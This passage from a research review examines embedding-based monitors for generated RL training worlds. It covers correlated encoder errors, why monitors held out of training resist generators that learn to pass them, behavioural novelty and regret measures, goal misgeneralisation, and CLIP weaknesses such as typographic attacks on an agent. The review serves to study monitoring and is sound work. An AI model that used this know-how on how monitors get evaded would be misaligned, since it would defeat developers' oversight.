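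Choosing encoders from different families helps, but not reliably. When Choi and colleagues picked the best performer from each family and kept the top four, the four had an effective size below 2 in 65% of 1,400 random splits of the data. Training the encoders on the task sometimes made their failures more alike. It lowered the effective size from 2.42 to about 1.7 for the optic cup, a small region inside the optic disc, but made little difference for polyps. A developer who tunes several encoders to detect the same faults in worlds may therefore lose some of the independence that justified using several.

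*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found similar correlations among 17 models that answer questions about images. On one benchmark, accuracy correlated at 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families, and the 17 models carried about as much information as three independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions, the most accurate model was right but a weighted vote of all 17 was wrong. A vote among monitors could likewise overrule a correct alarm.

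Better encoders may also be more alike. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* examines the proposal that networks' representations converge as they scale, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate language models make more similar errors. This would not necessarily make monitoring worse. If two encoders each miss 5% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.8, about 4.1% of defects get past both, compared with 5.5% in the earlier example. But nearly all of that improvement comes from the encoders' individual accuracy, and the second encoder catches less than a fifth of the defects the first one misses.

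Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence for the intersection argument in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They searched for images that differ from an original but produce nearly the same activity inside a network. Images optimized to match the deeper layers of a single network were unrecognizable. When they optimized each image against four convolutional networks in turn, other networks could recognize what it showed, so using all four ruled out many of the meaningless images that would match just one. Ordinary transformers, the type of network behind DINOv2 and many versions of CLIP, did not show this benefit.

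Apart from this search for matching images, the evidence covers errors on ordinary cases, not on cases a generator has searched for. If 5.5% of defects pass both encoders and the developer trains the generator on whatever passed, the generator learns from the defects both encoders missed. The case for several encoders therefore depends on keeping some of them out of training.

### A monitor that doesn't shape the generator

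*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, gives an argument for keeping a monitor out of training. Its example concerns tests for AI systems with unintended goals, but it also applies to generators. Suppose that 10% of a developer's training methods produce a sound generator, and that a monitor passes 90% of sound generators and 10% of unsound ones. The developer trains each generator without the monitor, tests it once at the end, and discards it if it fails. Of 100 generators, nine of the 10 sound ones and nine of the 90 unsound ones pass, so a generator that passes has a 50% chance of being sound.

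Now suppose the developer penalizes failing the test during training, and every unsound generator could pass with a small adjustment. Training will probably make that adjustment without fixing the underlying fault. Nearly every generator would then pass, and the chance that a passing generator is sound would fall back to about 10%. That figure relies on a judgment about how training usually goes, whereas the earlier 50% follows from the assumptions.

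A second held-out monitor of the same quality would raise the chance that a passing generator is sound from 50% to 90% if the two monitors' errors were independent, but only to 63% if they correlated at 0.5. Holding monitors out also requires more training, because only 18% of generators pass the single monitor in this example and the developer has to train five or six for each one accepted. A weak monitor helps little when the methods used rarely produce sound generators. If 1% of generators are sound and sound ones are only twice as likely to pass, a passing generator has about a 2% chance of being sound.

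A reply on the same site, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes that holding a test back is always better. The odds that a passing generator is sound equal the odds before the test, multiplied by how much more likely sound generators are to pass than unsound ones. Training on the test usually lowers that multiplier but might improve the starting odds. If a penalty raised the share of sound generators from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off even if every generator then passed. The objection is fair, and defenders of embedding monitors can accept it by training on some encoders and holding out others.

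According to the reply, successive attempts also aren't independent, because the methods come from the same people and share their assumptions. Suppose there is an even chance that none of a team's methods work and an even chance that 20% of them do. The average success rate is still 10%. But a team that keeps trying until a generator passes ends up with a sound one only 35% of the time, because an unsound generator eventually passes even when no method works. Each failed attempt should therefore make the team less confident that the next generator to pass is sound.

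### Drift that nobody aimed

A generator's outputs can change a lot without moving their embeddings only if the changes have small effects on the embedding or effects that cancel out. An ordinary reward has no term that favors such changes. Defenders of embedding monitors therefore expect most real drift to be visible in the embeddings, as checker errors were through the unmonitored clutter in the earlier example.

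Image compression offers some support for keeping embedding monitors. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (Muckley, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) compared codecs, which are programs that compress and restore images. Codecs that aim to stay close to the original pixels tend to blur fine texture when space is short. They did well on pixel error but poorly on FID and Kernel Inception Distance, which are computed from image embeddings. These measures picked up blur that came from optimizing for pixel accuracy, not from an attempt to evade them.

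Traces are harder to interpret when a generator is supposed to change. For example, GenEnv's tasks should shift as the agent improves, so their embeddings will move even when nothing is wrong. The developer still has to distinguish harmful movement from the movement training is meant to produce.

### When a second encoder confirms or overturns a gain

Muckley and colleagues also used a second encoder to check their result. Their codec, MS-ILLM, matched the FID of a leading competitor, HiFiC, with 30% to 40% fewer bits. But FID can fall when images better match the ImageNet categories that Inception learned, even if they look no better, and part of MS-ILLM's training used another network that had learned those categories. They therefore recomputed the distances on two collections of photographs with SwAV, an encoder that learns without labels. MS-ILLM still came out ahead at every bitrate,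 so matching ImageNet categories was unlikely to explain the whole gain.

The check worked because the researchers had a particular artifact in mind and chose an encoder less prone to it. It gives less protection against faults that the two encoders share. In one photograph containing text, both MS-ILLM and HiFiC made the lettering less legible than a simpler codec with a worse FID. That is a single example, but if an agent had to read such text, the world with the better embedding score could be worse for training.

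Van Assel and colleagues report a case in which other encoders contradicted an apparent improvement. A generator they trained with features copied from Inception had an FID of 4.88, which looked better than the 6.66 of a generator trained with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. But the first generator's pictures were visibly worse, and its distance under CLIP was 78.19, compared with 25.87 for the second. DINOv2 also ranked the first generator lower. The researchers treated CLIP as the independent check and left DINOv2 out of their main comparison because they had trained another generator with its relative, DINOv3.

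### Keeping a held-out monitor held out

Defenders of this view have to show that encoders' errors differ enough on the defects that matter, and that a held-out monitor can stay independent of training when developers act on its scores. Leaving an encoder out of the objective doesn't guarantee either. In *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use SigLIP, Inception and a masked autoencoder for training and hold out DINOv2, CLIP and ConvNeXt. But SigLIP and CLIP both learned from captioned images, so training a generator against SigLIP may also push it toward defects that CLIP misses.

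Developers can also reintroduce optimization pressure through how they respond when a generator fails the monitor. The monitor keeps much of its value if they discard the generator and start again with a different method, as the 50% example shows, but not if they adjust the same generator until it passes. If each variant of an unsound generator has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 variants will pass.

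Developers can limit this if they respond to an alarm by looking for a fault rather than trying to improve the score. If an alarm leads them to a checker that accepts incomplete orders, they can repair the checker and test it on incomplete orders, without using the embedding score to judge the repair. They can also hold back another encoder and use it only before a final decision. But once they use it to reject a generator and guide the next attempt, it starts to lose its value as a held-out check.

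## The case for measuring what agents do and learn

People who would measure agents directly argue that how similar two worlds look is a poor guide to whether they teach the same skills. Li and colleagues warn that agents trained in environments that are too similar may learn surface patterns instead of general abilities. A monitor that compares surface features is poorly suited to detecting this. Supporters of direct measurement would describe each world by how agents behave in it, or by how training in it changes them.

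### When appearance misleads

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so running there usually worked as well as looking for the cheese. When the researchers drew mazes at random, the mouse learned to run to the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else. A game with keys and chests needed a similar share, while in a third game 1% was enough.

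The mazes in which agents learn the right goal differ from the others in the position of one small object, the cheese. The experiments didn't use an encoder, but an encoder could easily miss this difference. Even an encoder that detected it might not reveal much about a whole collection of mazes. If moving the cheese shifts a maze's embedding by a distance δ, moving it in 1% of the mazes shifts the average embedding by at most 0.01δ.

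Worlds that look different can also have similar effects. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in one text environment at a time and tested it in others, including SciWorld, a simulated laboratory whose tasks resemble those of ALFWorld, a simulated household. Before reinforcement learning, the model completed 18.0% of the SciWorld tasks. Training in ALFWorld, the most similar environment, lowered this the most, to 10.0%, compared with 13.0% after Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and 13.8% after WebShop (a simulated online store). Because all three lowered the score, the result concerns how well training preserves a skill. Liu and colleagues used only four environments and call their evidence indicative.

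Embedding distances also can't represent that training in one environment often helps in a second more than the reverse, because they are the same in both directions. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a model separately in six environments and tested each version in all of them. Two of the environments, Craigslist and Marketplace, were price negotiations. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score by 0.317, while training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score by only 0.184. Still, these were the two largest gains between environments, and an encoder reading the descriptions would probably have placed the two price negotiations close together.

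What an agent learns from an environment may also depend on the agent. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained in WebShop or ALFWorld consistently improved in environments they had not seen. Liu and colleagues trained agents in the same two environments, but those agents usually got worse in other environments. The papers used different test environments, which may explain part of the disagreement.

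Appearance still clearly affects learning. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to the text their model read while training in WebShop, without changing the task, and total success in the other three environments rose by 33.4%. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues built six environments in two versions, one presented as text and the other as images, with the same task logic. One model trained on all six text versions performed 1.3% worse than separate models did. With images the loss was 10.7%, though nearly half of it came from a small sudoku. The defensible claim is therefore that the distance between two appearances is a poor predictor of the effect on learning.

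### Ranking a population of agents

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes a world by how a group of agents rank in it. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers that cross obstacle courses. The system maintains 40 active courses and trains one agent on each. It creates new courses by altering existing ones, discards those that are too easy or too hard for its agents, and keeps the most novel. It also tries agents on each other's courses and replaces a course's agent when another does better.

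An earlier version of POET measured novelty with features its designers chose, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. Enhanced POET instead runs every active and archived agent on a course and records the scores. It then clips very low and very high scores, because an agent that fails outright or has already mastered the course gives little information about learning. It replaces the scores with ranks and rescales them from −0.5 to 0.5, which gives each course a list with one number per agent. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists. A course's novelty is its average distance to its five nearest neighbors, which can include archived courses.

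An agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but it steps over high stumps better than any other agent. With five agents, the list of ranks for flat ground might be (−0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5), where the first entry is the raised-leg walker's. On the stumps, that agent takes the top rank and the others each drop one place, giving (0.5, −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25). The distance between the two lists is √(1² + 4 × 0.25²), or about 1.12. Repainting the flat course would leave every rank unchanged, so it would add no novelty.

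On the original courses, the ranking method produced as much variety and difficulty as the hand-chosen features but took 82.4% more computation. Unlike those features, it also works when nobody knows which features to list. Wang, Lehman and colleagues used it with small neural networks that generate terrain of almost any shape. Their system was still creating and solving new courses after 60,000 rounds, while the earlier POET stalled at around 20,000. Much of that improvement probably comes from the richer terrain, since the paper attributes the stall to the older version's limited obstacles.

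Rankings also miss some errors. If a faulty checker gives every agent the same number of undeserved points, neither the ranking nor the course's description changes.

### Scoring unfamiliar experience

In *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025) object that Enhanced POET needs a population of agents, and that a new ranking doesn't mean an agent has experienced anything new. Their method, CENIE, needs only one agent. It rates a world as novel if the agent's experience there differs from its earlier experience.

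CENIE stores recent experience as pairs x = (s, a), where s is the state the agent was in and a is the action it took. It fits a Gaussian mixture model to these pairs, which approximates their distribution with a weighted sum of K bell curves:

p(x) = α₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + α_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

Each bell curve N has a weight α, a mean μ and a covariance Σ. The agent then tries a candidate world without learning from it, and the world's novelty is

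−(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_T)]

where x₁ to x_T are the pairs from that attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number describes each pair and that past experience follows a standard bell curve. An attempt that stays at 0, the most familiar value, scores 0.92, and an attempt that stays at 2 scores 2.92. CENIE discards its oldest pairs as new ones arrive, so a kind of world the agent has not met for a long time can count as novel again.

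Teoh and colleagues combined this score with regret, the gap between the best possible result in a world and the agent's own result. Existing methods, such as PLR and ACCEL, already chose training worlds by estimated regret. In a racing game, adding novelty raised the average return on 20 unfamiliar tracks from 392 to 553, while novelty without regret reached 465. For two-legged walkers, adding novelty raised the share of possible experience that agents covered from 43.4% to 55.3% with PLR and from 42.5% to 47.6% with ACCEL. The ACCEL agents did better on new courses than the PLR agents despite their narrower coverage, so breadth of experience is evidently an incomplete measure of what an agent has learned. Teoh and colleagues suggest that ACCEL benefits from raising difficulty gradually.

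CENIE also resembles an embedding monitor more than its description suggests. In the racing game, it fits the mixture model to features that an image network extracts from the agent's view, and in a maze game, it fits the model to the internal memory of the agent's own network. Errors in those representations become errors in the novelty score. A television showing random static would keep producing unfamiliar states, so CENIE might rate a room with one as highly novel even if the agent learned nothing there. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend balancing novelty against regret.

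### Profiles of abilities and conflicting gradients

Zhu and colleagues designed Ability-aware Environment Selection (AES) to choose a small set of training environments from a large pool. They collected 200 environments from earlier work, including puzzles, board games and rooms to navigate. In each, they recorded 20 attempts by a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and 20 by the stronger Gemini-3-Flash, so the records would include both failures and successes. GPT-5 divided the attempts into short units of behavior, such as identifying a target's position, and merged units with the same meaning. It then separated core abilities, which the task requires, from supporting ones such as formatting an answer. Each environment's profile records its abilities, how often each occurs, and which ones tend to follow others. The 200 profiles contained 72 core abilities.

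AES starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the environment with the highest

gain = new coverage − redundancy − conflict

New coverage is the total weight of the abilities that the environment would add to the set, with core abilities counting for more. Redundancy is the environment's similarity to the closest profile already in the set. Conflict depends on gradients, which give the direction in which training would move the model's parameters. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for two environments, their conflict is −cos(g₁, g₂) when the cosine is negative, and zero otherwise. AES subtracts the environment's largest conflict with any environment in the set.

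A small training step along g₁ changes expected reward in the other environment roughly in proportion to g₁·g₂, so a negative value means that training in one environment initially harms performance in the other. For example, two candidates might each add one core ability with a weight of 1. If the first has a redundancy of 0.2 and a conflict of 0.6, its gain is 0.2. If the second has a redundancy of 0.5 and no conflict, its gain is 0.5, so AES ranks it higher even though it resembles the existing set more closely. Conflict, like an embedding distance, is the same in both directions, so it can't represent the asymmetry between Craigslist and Marketplace.

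AES covered all 72 core abilities with 30 environments. Among related methods, R-Diverse compares tasks by the skills they exercise, and Q-DEG uses embeddings of agents' policies.

### Did the behavioral selection work better?

Zhu and colleagues set aside 30 environments for testing, which left 170 in the full pool. Averaged over two model sizes and over familiar and unseen environments, training on the AES selection improved scores by 95.6% relative to the starting model, while training on the full pool improved them by 43.4%. These averages are skewed in favor of AES because the familiar environments were the 30 that AES had chosen. In the unseen environments, the smaller model improved by 40.3% with AES and 7.5% with the full pool, and the larger model improved by 47.1% with AES and 15.9% with the full pool.

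All of these runs had the same training budget, so a model trained on the full pool got less training in each environment. When Zhu and colleagues gave every environment 256 training samples, the smaller model's success on unseen single-turn tasks was 20.5% with the full pool and 21.0% with AES. Most of the single-turn advantage therefore seems to come from concentrating a fixed budget on fewer environments. On multi-turn tasks, AES kept its lead, at 12.2 compared with 9.8, while using less than a fifth of the data.

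The comparison with embeddings is more directly relevant to monitoring. Zhu and colleagues used an encoder to choose 30 environments whose embeddings were far apart, once using the environments' descriptions and once using their code. They also removed parts of AES to see which mattered. The results below are for the smaller model in unseen environments, where it scored 13.8 on single-turn tasks and 9.5 on multi-turn tasks before training.

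| How the environments were chosen | Number | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, across human categories | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 2.2% |
| Embeddings of descriptions | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 2.8% |
| Embeddings of code | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 | 19.5% |
| AES without the conflict term | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 | 2.8% |
| AES without the redundancy term | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 | 25.3% |
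| Full AES | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 | 40.3% |

Embeddings of descriptions were barely better than random choice, which is evidence against relying on them. But ability profiles without the conflict term did no better, and embeddings of code beat both. AES's advantage apparently came from the gradients. This favors measuring how training changes an agent over listing what the agent does, though it leaves open how well code embeddings would perform with the same conflict term. AES also still relies partly on text encoders, because it computes redundancy from embeddings of the ability labels.

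### Differences that agents ignore

A behavioral measure can miss a feature that agents don't yet respond to. A mouse that always runs to the corner takes the same route wherever the cheese is, so the route gives no sign that a maze is unusual. Ranking several such mice wouldn't help, since they would all ignore the cheese's position.

Regret can reveal the difference because it compares the mouse's reward with the highest reward it could have received. If reaching the cheese is worth 1 and the mouse gets 0, its regret is 1, so a method that favors high-regret mazes will select more mazes like that one. When the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of mazes, the mouse learned the right goal with such methods but not with random selection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that if an agent's highest average regret across all mixtures of possible worlds is within ε of the lowest achievable,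 its return on every such mixture is within ε of the best possible.

The best possible return is hard to find in practice. One common estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in that world. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in a maze, the estimate is 0, so the regret appears to be 0 − 0 = 0 even though this is where the agent is most mistaken. ACCEL with this estimate performed worse than random selection in the game with keys and chests, where agents rarely did well by luck in the informative levels. When a separate program calculated the true best return, ACCEL taught the right goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was informative. No estimate helps if informative levels never appear, but ACCEL could still succeed when its edits could create them.

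Regret also relies on the world's own reward, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume is correct. If a checker accepts incomplete orders, an agent that submits them gets the maximum score, so its regret is zero. To catch such a fault, a developer has to train an agent in the world and then test it on tasks with a trusted checker.

### The price of running agents

Embedding a world takes one pass through an encoder, while a behavioral measure requires agents to attempt the world, often many times. A full run of Enhanced POET, including training, took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, even though each agent had fewer than 3,000 parameters. To estimate gradients, Zhu and colleagues sampled 100 tasks per environment and had the model attempt each one 16 times. At that rate, 200 environments require 320,000 attempts, more than twice the roughly 123,000 in one of their main training runs. Testing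 transfer directly takes even more compute, because each environment needs its own training run.

Developers can run fewer agent tests by testing only a random sample of worlds. If 1% of worlds have a fault that an agent test would expose, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty world. If only one world in 10,000 has such a fault, the same chance requires a sample of about 30,000, so sampling is better suited to tracking a generator's overall drift than to finding rare bad worlds.

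A developer may also be able to reuse the measurements for a different model. Zhu and colleagues selected environments using gradients from Qwen3-VL-4B, then trained InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, on them. Its success rate on unseen single-turn tasks was 18.3%, compared with 13.4% when it was trained on a random selection. This suggests that the measurements reflected properties of the environments as well as of Qwen3-VL-4B.

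### When the learner shapes the measure

If the agent being trained also supplies the measurements, a score can change because the world changed or because the agent did. CENIE's novelty scores depend on what the agent has recently experienced, and gradient conflicts depend on its current parameters. An agent that stops exploring may make very different worlds appear alike, because it takes the same few actions in all of them. If those scores determine which worlds it trains in, the agent may get few chances to start exploring again.

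Using several agents is one remedy. Zhu and colleagues used two models of different strengths, and Enhanced POET compares dozens of walkers trained on different courses. But agents with similar training may ignore the same features, and using several encoders has the same limitation.

A developer can deal with the changing measure more directly by saving some reference agents, stopping their training, and running them on every new batch of worlds. A shift in their scores then reflects a change in the worlds. Enhanced POET's archived agents serve roughly this purpose. But once tasks become so hard that all the frozen agents fail, their scores no longer distinguish a difficult world from an impossible one. The developer then has to add stronger agents, and can run old and new agents on the same saved worlds to keep the scores comparable.

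If a frozen agent's scores help train the generator, the agent is a fixed target, and the argument against fixed encoders applies to it too. Measuring behavior may leave less room for hidden faults than measuring appearance, because behavior is closer to what the developer cares about, but the reference agents' scores still need to stay out of the generator's reward.

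## What CLIP and similar encoders fail to register, and what misleads them

How easily a generator could evade an embedding monitor depends partly on the errors the encoder already makes without optimization pressure. Researchers have measured these errors mostly for CLIP, and mostly on photographs, diagrams and captions rather than generated worlds. The measurements are still a useful starting point because a monitor that embeds frames or descriptions of a generated world would use the same encoders.

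### Different images with nearly the same embedding

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, used a second encoder, DINOv2, to look for excessive invariance in CLIP. They embedded images from two large collections with both encoders and kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 with CLIP but below 0.6 with DINOv2. They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of the pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% of them correctly.

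With GPT-4's help, Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds: orientation, the presence of a specific feature, an object's state, the number of objects, their relative positions, color, physical structure, text, and the camera's viewpoint. Several of these could easily matter in a training world. An agent loading a dishwasher has to respond to whether the door is open (a difference of state), and an agent following signs has to respond to the direction of an arrow.

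The researchers turned the nine kinds into a test with 15 pairs of images for each. An encoder gets credit for a pair only if it matches both images with the right captions, so guessing separately for each image would earn credit 25% of the time. Ten CLIP-type models scored between 19.3% and 39.3%, and an OpenAI model scored lowest. Larger models and more training data helped with color and state, where the best scores were 66.7% and 73.3%. No model exceeded 26.7% on orientation or written text.

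An encoder can score below chance here because an OpenAI version of CLIP had already placed the two images in most of the pairs close together. The scores therefore don't show how often CLIP fails on ordinary images. A collection of a million images contains about 500 billion pairs, so a search will find some errors even if they are extremely rare. But a generator that proposes many worlds and learns from the ones with high rewards is also searching, so the rarity of errors gives a monitor only limited protection. The list of nine is probably incomplete, since the method can't find differences that DINOv2 also misses.

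Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un²CLIP*, reduced some of these errors by retraining the encoder. They started with a generator that draws a picture from a CLIP embedding alone. If the original shows a dog facing left and the redrawn dog faces right, the embedding probably didn't preserve the direction. They then froze this generator and adjusted the encoder E to maximize the average of

log p(x | E(x))

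which is the log probability that the generator assigns to the original image x when it receives only the embedding. Raising this average makes the embedding carry more information about the image. The OpenAI model's score on the nine kinds of difference rose from 19.3% to 32.6%, compared with 25.9% and 31.9% for two related methods, DIVA and GenHancer. Its score on orientation fell from 13.3% to zero, though that is a change from two correct pairs to none. An encoder can evidently improve on average and still miss a particular difference that matters to a developer.

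Images that differ in only one important detail are harder still. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, edited 800 figures from mathematics problems and other exam questions so that the correct answer to each question changed. The CLIP similarity between the original and edited figures averaged 0.95, and 0.97 for a set of geometry problems, although people could reliably detect the differences. The high similarity is unsurprising, because the researchers meant the figures to look alike and pixel-based measures also rated them as close. Still, a training world could contain the same kind of edit, such as a changed digit on a gauge that an agent has to read.

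The images contain enough information to separate these pairs. Shi and colleagues tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on one figure at a time. The models did about equally well on both versions, and the largest, a Qwen3-VL model, answered 88.8% of the questions about one version correctly. Such models use many vectors for each image, whereas the usual CLIP monitor would keep only one.

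CLIP's text embeddings have a similar weakness. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) changed one element in each of several thousand captions and compared CLIP's text vectors before and after. The average similarity was 0.943 after changing a color and 0.992, an angle of about 7 degrees, after changing the relation between objects. A monitor that compared descriptions this way might therefore count two worlds as duplicates even if one was solvable, with the key on top of a locked box, and the other was unsolvable, with the key inside it.

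### Is the information missing, or lost in the comparison?

Two embeddings can be highly similar and still encode the difference between their images. The best-studied case is which attribute belongs to which object. CLIP often matches a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle with the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle". Some researchers concluded that CLIP treats a scene as a bag of words, a list of the things and colors present with no record of how they go together.

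Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether the image embeddings lack this information. They left CLIP unchanged and trained linear probes on its embeddings. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. For example, a probe might predict the color of the cube in a scene. They tested the probes on combinations of object and attribute that were not in the probes' training data.

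The researchers also tried a small correction to the matching. They trained a matrix A on correct captions and captions with the attributes swapped, then compared each image embedding with At instead of the original text embedding t. The table gives the share of correct answers on three sets of artificial scenes, one with simple shapes and two with animals.

| Scenes | Matching captions with CLIP | Probe on image embeddings | Matching captions after the correction |
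|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (shapes) | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Random guessing would score 0.50 on both matching tests and 0.12 or 0.25 on the probes. Most of the information was therefore in the image embeddings, but the ordinary comparison with text did not use it.

Some of the probes' success on CLIP may not require any record of which attribute goes with which object. Koishigarina and colleagues trained an encoder to record only which attributes were present, and a probe on its image embeddings still reached 0.66. Probe accuracy on CLIP's image embeddings also fell as scenes became more crowded, from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, and a generated room may contain dozens. On captions of real photographs, the correction raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.82 for relations but only from 0.63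 to 0.69 for attributes.

*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) gives a more pessimistic assessment of comparing single vectors. Its method keeps a vector for each caption word and image patch, computes the similarity of each word-patch pair, and trains a small network to score the resulting map. According to both papers, CLIP's ordinary comparison loses the information. They differ on whether a linear correction to one vector is enough or the encoder's output has to keep more detail about where things are.

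Look-alike objects show a similar gap between what an embedding contains and what can be extracted by comparing it with captions. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?*, collected about 1,200 images of real things and of toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances, in 16 categories such as dogs and cars. They classified each image by comparing it with a caption for the real thing and one for a look-alike, and were right 81% of the time with their best pair of captions.

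They then averaged the difference between the embeddings of look-alikes and real objects, leaving out the category under test. This gave a single direction in the embedding space, and an image's position along it separated look-alikes from real objects with 88% accuracy. Combining the direction with a caption raised accuracy to about 95%. These were the best results across several settings, so they may be slightly optimistic, but the direction worked for categories that weren't used to calculate it.

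### Cosine distance or a trained probe

A monitor that compares images by cosine distance can miss a small but important change when larger, harmless changes are also present. For embeddings of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors is 2(1 − cos), where cos is their cosine similarity, so the monitor adds up the squared differences in every direction with equal weight. This problem is related to CLIP's trouble with matching text, which doesn't affect the monitor directly because it doesn't use captions.

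Suppose closing a door always moves a world's embedding by 0.1 in the same direction, and ordinary worlds vary in that direction with a standard deviation of 0.02. The cosine similarity between the open-door and closed-door versions is 1 − 0.1²/2, or 0.995, so a monitor that relies on it would treat them as near-duplicates. But a probe that uses only that direction would measure a change of five standard deviations.

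A door that moves the embedding slightly uses up some of the monitor's tolerance, so a more sensitive test could detect it. By contrast, in the earlier argument about optimization, the worlds had identical embeddings, so no threshold could remove the evader's gain. The finding that embeddings retain more than cosine similarity reveals therefore supports keeping embedding monitors, if they compare worlds differently.

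One easy change is to subtract what all the worlds' embeddings have in common. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) embedded pictures of single words, printed in black on white. One pair of related words had a similarity of about 0.98, largely because the pictures shared the same plain design. After the average embedding of 10,000 such pictures was subtracted, almost the same pair of words had a similarity of 0.52. Worlds built with the same game engine or art style would also look more similar because of what they share, and a developer could subtract their average embedding too.

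A trained probe is more sensitive than either version of cosine distance, but only to the difference it was trained on. Training a probe to detect impassable doorways requires labeled examples of them, and the probe will do little to detect floating furniture. A probe may also fail in unfamiliar scenes. In *StyleComposer* (2026), the same edit to an image moved its CLIP embedding in different directions depending on the scene, because the embedding combines content and appearance. A probe trained on kitchen doors might therefore not work on warehouse doors, though the look-alike direction shows that some differences carry over between scenes. It makes sense to use probes for faults a developer can already name and distances for broad changes nobody anticipated.

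### Written words that change the embedding

The standard example of oversensitivity dates from 2021, when Goh and colleagues attached a piece of paper reading "iPod" to a Granny Smith apple. CLIP labeled the apple correctly without the paper, but labeled it "iPod" with near certainty once the paper was attached. They called this a typographic attack.

OpenAI attributes the error to the same abstraction that makes CLIP useful. Some units in the network respond to a thing whether it is photographed, drawn or named in writing. One such unit responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog could make CLIP label the dog a piggy bank.

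The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected in the Alignment Newsletter that the test exaggerates the error. CLIP had to complete a caption with a single category, and no category described an apple with a note on it. The embedding may well record both the fruit and the paper. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied with evidence that better-worded captions greatly reduce the error, which supports Shah's point. The objection matters for monitoring because a monitor based on distances between embeddings doesn't choose labels. If the embedding still records the apple and adds the word on the note, the note could affect such a monitor much less than it affects labeling.

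Later measurements show that the effect is widespread. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested 99 encoders on 1,162 photographs of objects beside handwritten notes, with 660 kinds of object and 206 misleading words or phrases. Each encoder matched each photograph to one of two labels, the object's name or the text on the note. The handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points compared with the same photographs with the writing covered. Typed words added digitally lowered accuracy by 36 points.

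The encoders behind this average differed widely. One OpenAI model fell from 99.1% to 40.1%, while a version of SigLIP, which also learned from captions, fell only from 99.2% to 81.4%. Size made no noticeable difference, but encoders with the same design scored from 68.4% to 91.8% with the notes visible, depending on their training data.

In one of those comparisons, an encoder trained on a large pool of captioned images scored 88.7%, but the score dropped to 71.2% when the training set included only the pairs that CLIP rated as good matches. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the filter passed CLIP's weakness on to the new encoder. One plausible reason is that CLIP gives high ratings to images that contain the words of their own captions. A developer who uses CLIP to select worlds that match their descriptions could similarly end up with too many worlds full of labels and signs.

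SCAM doesn't fully answer Shah's objection, because it also forces a choice between two labels that both describe something in the picture. *Scendi Score* (Ospanov, Jalali and Farnia, 2024) offers more direct evidence because it groups image embeddings without using labels, which is close to what a clustering monitor does. When images had words written on them, the main groups of CLIP embeddings followed the words instead of the content. A clustering monitor might therefore treat a hundred copies of one kitchen as a varied collection if each had a different word on the wall, and might treat a kitchen, a ship and a cave as one kind of world if they all had the same word.

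### A robot that picked up the sticker

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested whether the error can change what an agent does. Their robot had to find a named object in a simulated home, pick it up and carry it to a given place. CLIP compared each object in view with the target's name, and the robot accepted any object with a similarity above 0.28. The researchers chose that threshold because, without a sticker present, real targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. They then put a sticker with the target's name on a surface along the robot's route, where the robot would usually see it before the target.

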